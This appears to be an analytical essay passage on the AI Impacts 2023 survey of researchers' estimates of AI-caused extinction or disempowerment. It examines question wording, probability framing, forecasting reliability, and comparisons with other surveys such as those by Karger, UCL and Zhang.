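The organisers never asked about extinction alone. The impact question mentions it only as an example, and the direct questions ask about extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. A researcher who thinks people are more likely to lose control of their future than to die out could therefore answer 10% while putting the chance of extinction itself at 1%.

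Grace wrote in the AI Impacts FAQ that she chose the broad wording to include scenarios that effectively end humanity, even if some people survive. She accepts that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that "there is some evidence that the fraction is low". Some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about other things. She adds that "extinction" may suggest different causes than "disempowerment", so shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

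Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as disempowerment. Read strictly, "similarly permanent and severe" excludes a bad labour market. But in another part of the survey, 47% thought that near-full automation leaving most people "economically powerless" deserved substantial or extreme concern, and someone reading quickly might have counted that as disempowerment. Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations caused that level of concern for 73%, and respondents may have differed on whether a permanent dictatorship of that kind counted.

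Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents imagined were extinction or disempowerment, because answers to the impact question were close to those on the direct questions. The medians are close, but the mean is 9% on the impact question and 14% to 19% on the direct questions. Even a perfect match would show only that respondents meant one of these two outcomes rather than a milder disaster. To learn which one, the organisers would have to ask about each separately.

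### How far the wording moves the answers

In the 2023 survey, the median was higher for a catastrophe from loss of control than for a catastrophe from AI by any route, even though the second includes the first. Grace had noticed the same oddity in 2022. Each respondent saw only one of the direct questions, so no one contradicted themselves. Chance may account for some of the gap, but naming a cause probably also makes the catastrophe easier to picture. Respondents asked only about "future AI advances" have to imagine how it would happen.

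Wording affected some other answers in the survey far more than it affected the extinction answers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is mostly a set of tasks. Respondents also gave either the chance of HLMI by a certain year or the year by which it would have a certain chance. The 50% point was 34 years away with the first method and 17 years away with the second. The extinction answers look fairly steady by comparison, with medians of 5% or 10% on all four questions.

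The impact question drew the lowest answers, although in two respects it ought to draw higher ones. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist, and "extremely bad" covers any disaster on that scale. (On the other hand, the general question also takes in catastrophes from AI well short of HLMI.)

Part of the gap is probably due to respondents having to divide 100% among five outcomes, which made them allow for good and middling futures. Someone asked for a single number can answer without considering the alternatives. When people judge rival outcomes one at a time, their probabilities often add up to more than 100%.

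Dividing an answer among five boxes can also inflate a small probability, because some people dislike leaving a box empty and an even split would put 20% in each. Some respondents may have counted disempowerment as "on balance bad", which got 18% on average. The organisers could test how much the missing alternatives matter by asking a random half of respondents to enter the chance of avoiding catastrophe alongside the chance of suffering it.

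### Whether people write 10% when they mean "small"

Few people deal with probabilities below 1% in daily life. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely may write 5% or 10% because those look like small numbers.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates to estimate existential risks from AI, in an experiment that Grace and colleagues discuss as a caveat to their own results. Some participants first read the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than the others'. Dividing 5% by a million gives 1 in 20 million.

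Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that someone who means 0.0001% but feels they must type a whole number would type 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see why they would type 5. If 5% stands for less than 1%, the many answers of 10% and 50% also need explaining. She adds that, as far as she knows, only one study has found the effect, and that the lower answers may be no more reliable than the higher ones, since a list of the odds of lightning strikes and similar events could just as easily make people's estimates too low.

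She also argues that reflection doesn't shrink these estimates, because people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines didn't give lower ones. Both of the paper's tables show this, although they contradict each other in other ways. But people who find the danger plausible are more likely to think about it, so their answers can't show how reflection would change everyone else's.

Grace's reply is convincing against a millionfold error, but even a twofold error could greatly change the share of respondents who give at least a 10% chance. If everyone's considered estimate were half the number they typed, only those who typed 20% or more would still count toward that share. On the general question, at least a quarter of respondents typed 19% or more, so the share could fall from 47% to about a quarter. The drop could be steeper on the impact question, where only about one in ten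 gave the worst outcome 25% or more.

Elsewhere in the questionnaire, the organisers labelled probabilities under 10% "very unlikely" and those from 10% to 40% "unlikely". On that scale, many of the respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction think it unlikely.

### Experts in AI, not in forecasting

Grace and colleagues themselves caution that subject-matter experts tend to forecast poorly and that nobody has an established method for questions like these. The answers also varied so much that only a limited number can be close to the truth.

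The forecasts were also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years closer, after moving by only one year in the previous six. Some revision was reasonable because ChatGPT came out between the surveys, but a shift this large in fourteen months shows that the earlier forecast was not firm.

Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. That works best when people make unrelated errors, and researchers who read the same papers and news may well make some of the same errors. Averaging also doesn't correct the share of researchers who answered 10% or higher, because that share counts individual answers. Suppose every researcher's settled view were 5%, but their survey answers scattered around it. Some answers would be 10% or higher and count towards the share, even though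 no researcher's settled view was that high.

A respondent's estimate also depends on how fast they expect AI to advance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts' forecasts implied that an AI catastrophe killing 10% of the world's population was five times as likely if progress was rapid as if it was slow. Two respondents to the AI Impacts survey could agree about the danger at any given speed and still give very different answers because they expect different speeds.

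Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that the question is still worth asking because governments have to guess at a technology's harms and benefits when they decide whether to rush or regulate it. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever has to decide.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) reject the approach altogether. They object that the organisers treated researchers as having special knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities reveals very little about how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. The second objection is only partly fair, because the published answers vary enormously. People hide that variation when they reduce the answers to a single percentage.

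### What else the same people believed

Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. A researcher could hold this view and still give extinction a 10% chance, for example by giving 60% to good outcomes and 30% to neutral ones. Of all respondents, 64% gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome, and 59% of those who leaned towards bad outcomes still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

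The headline figure is harder to reconcile with respondents' views of other people's fears. The organisers asked 671 of them how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" come from misunderstanding AI research. Of these, 11% answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent", a total of 55%. But the question covers every sort of concern and doesn't specify whose. A researcher might think that the public fears the wrong things, such as robots that become conscious and hate people, and still see a 10% chance of disaster from another cause.

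Other answers suggest that many respondents took the danger seriously without being alarmed by it:

- 54% thought that the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning about advanced AI ("you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want") described a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. They did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.
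- 70% wanted society to give more priority to research on AI safety.
- 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% preferred the current speed and 39% wanted it faster.

On the direct questions, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, but only 35% preferred slower progress. So at least about one in ten saw that much risk and still didn't want to slow down. The organisers had told respondents to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, so nobody had to worry about handing the lead to a rival. Some may have thought the benefits worth the risk, or that a delay would not make AI safer. Others may not have meant their 10% very seriously.

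### What other surveys found

Karger and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) about extinction alone, which makes their survey a useful check. The table sets their results beside four other surveys. Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers a version of the impact question, Michael and colleagues surveyed computational linguists, and the polling firm Generation Lab surveyed computer science professors. The details of all these come from Grace and colleagues. The fourth survey is by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL).

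| Survey | Who answered | When | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues | AI experts | 2022 | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | median 3% |
| Karger and colleagues | 88 superforecasters | 2022 | The same | median 0.38% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 524 authors from NeurIPS or ICML | 2019 | Long-run impact of HLMI | median 2% for "extremely bad" |
| Michael and colleagues | 327 computational linguists | 2022 | Is it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war? | 36% agreed |
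| Generation Lab | 216 computer science professors | 2023 | Where "we will land with AI in the end" | 72% optimistic, 17% pessimistic |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers | June–July 2024 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |

The AI experts' 3% fits quite well with the median of 5% on the 100-year question, which covers a longer period and includes disempowerment. The 3% is a rough figure, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 10%.

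The superforecasters' estimate was about eight times lower, which supports the view that AI researchers overestimate the risk. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction. AI researchers also know more about the technology than superforecasters do.

A 2019 survey counts slightly against the claim that the median never changes. AI Impacts found a median of 5% for the worst outcome in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but another team found a median of 2% in 2019 among researchers who had published at two of the same conferences.

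Other researchers have studied the reasons behind such numbers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts about their disagreement ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe). He observed that even experts are often sceptical of research on catastrophic risk. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier AI companies and universities. They too disagreed about how dangerous it would be for AI to improve itself and whether runaway improvement is possible.

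### Why so few name extinction as their main worry

The UCL result seems to directly contradict the 2023 survey. The team's UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not".

The question can't show how many researchers worry about a particular harm, because it let each respondent name only one. Just 10.6% gave the most common reply, malicious use, but that doesn't mean the other 89% are unconcerned about criminals using AI. A person can put their chance of dying from heart disease at well over 10% and still name money as their biggest worry. Researchers may likewise name a harm that is already happening, such as misinformation, rather than one that might come in fifty years.

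The 2023 respondents showed the same pattern. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh of eleven by the share who chose "extreme". The two surveys therefore differ much more in their questions than in the views of AI researchers.

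The UCL survey is still evidence against a strong reading of the headline figure. In it, 3.4% named existential risk, 4.0% named alignment and control (keeping AI in line with human values and under human control) and 1.0% named disempowerment. At most 8.4% named any of the three, since the team could file one reply under several headings. If 47% of these researchers would also give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, fewer than one in five of that 47% regard it as their main worry about AI. Anyone who took a 10% chance of the end of humanity at face value would find it hard to rank hype or privacy as a greater worry.

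The UCL survey also has sampling problems. O'Donovan and colleagues expect some self-selection among those who replied, and they report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The final data include 4,260 people, or 4.3% of the 99,516 invited, which explains the 4% that Grace quotes.

### Newer results

AI Impacts has since published the 2024 round of the survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Anyone who quotes the range from 37.8% to 51.4% should therefore say that it comes from the 2023 survey. The website describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but this must be a mistake, since the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

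Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, 35% preferred slower progress. Opinion may well have shifted since then, but the 2023 question was about the speed of AI progress in general and didn't offer stopping as an option. Support for a slowdown also doesn't show how likely a researcher thinks extinction is, because they could want one to protect jobs or to give regulators time to catch up.
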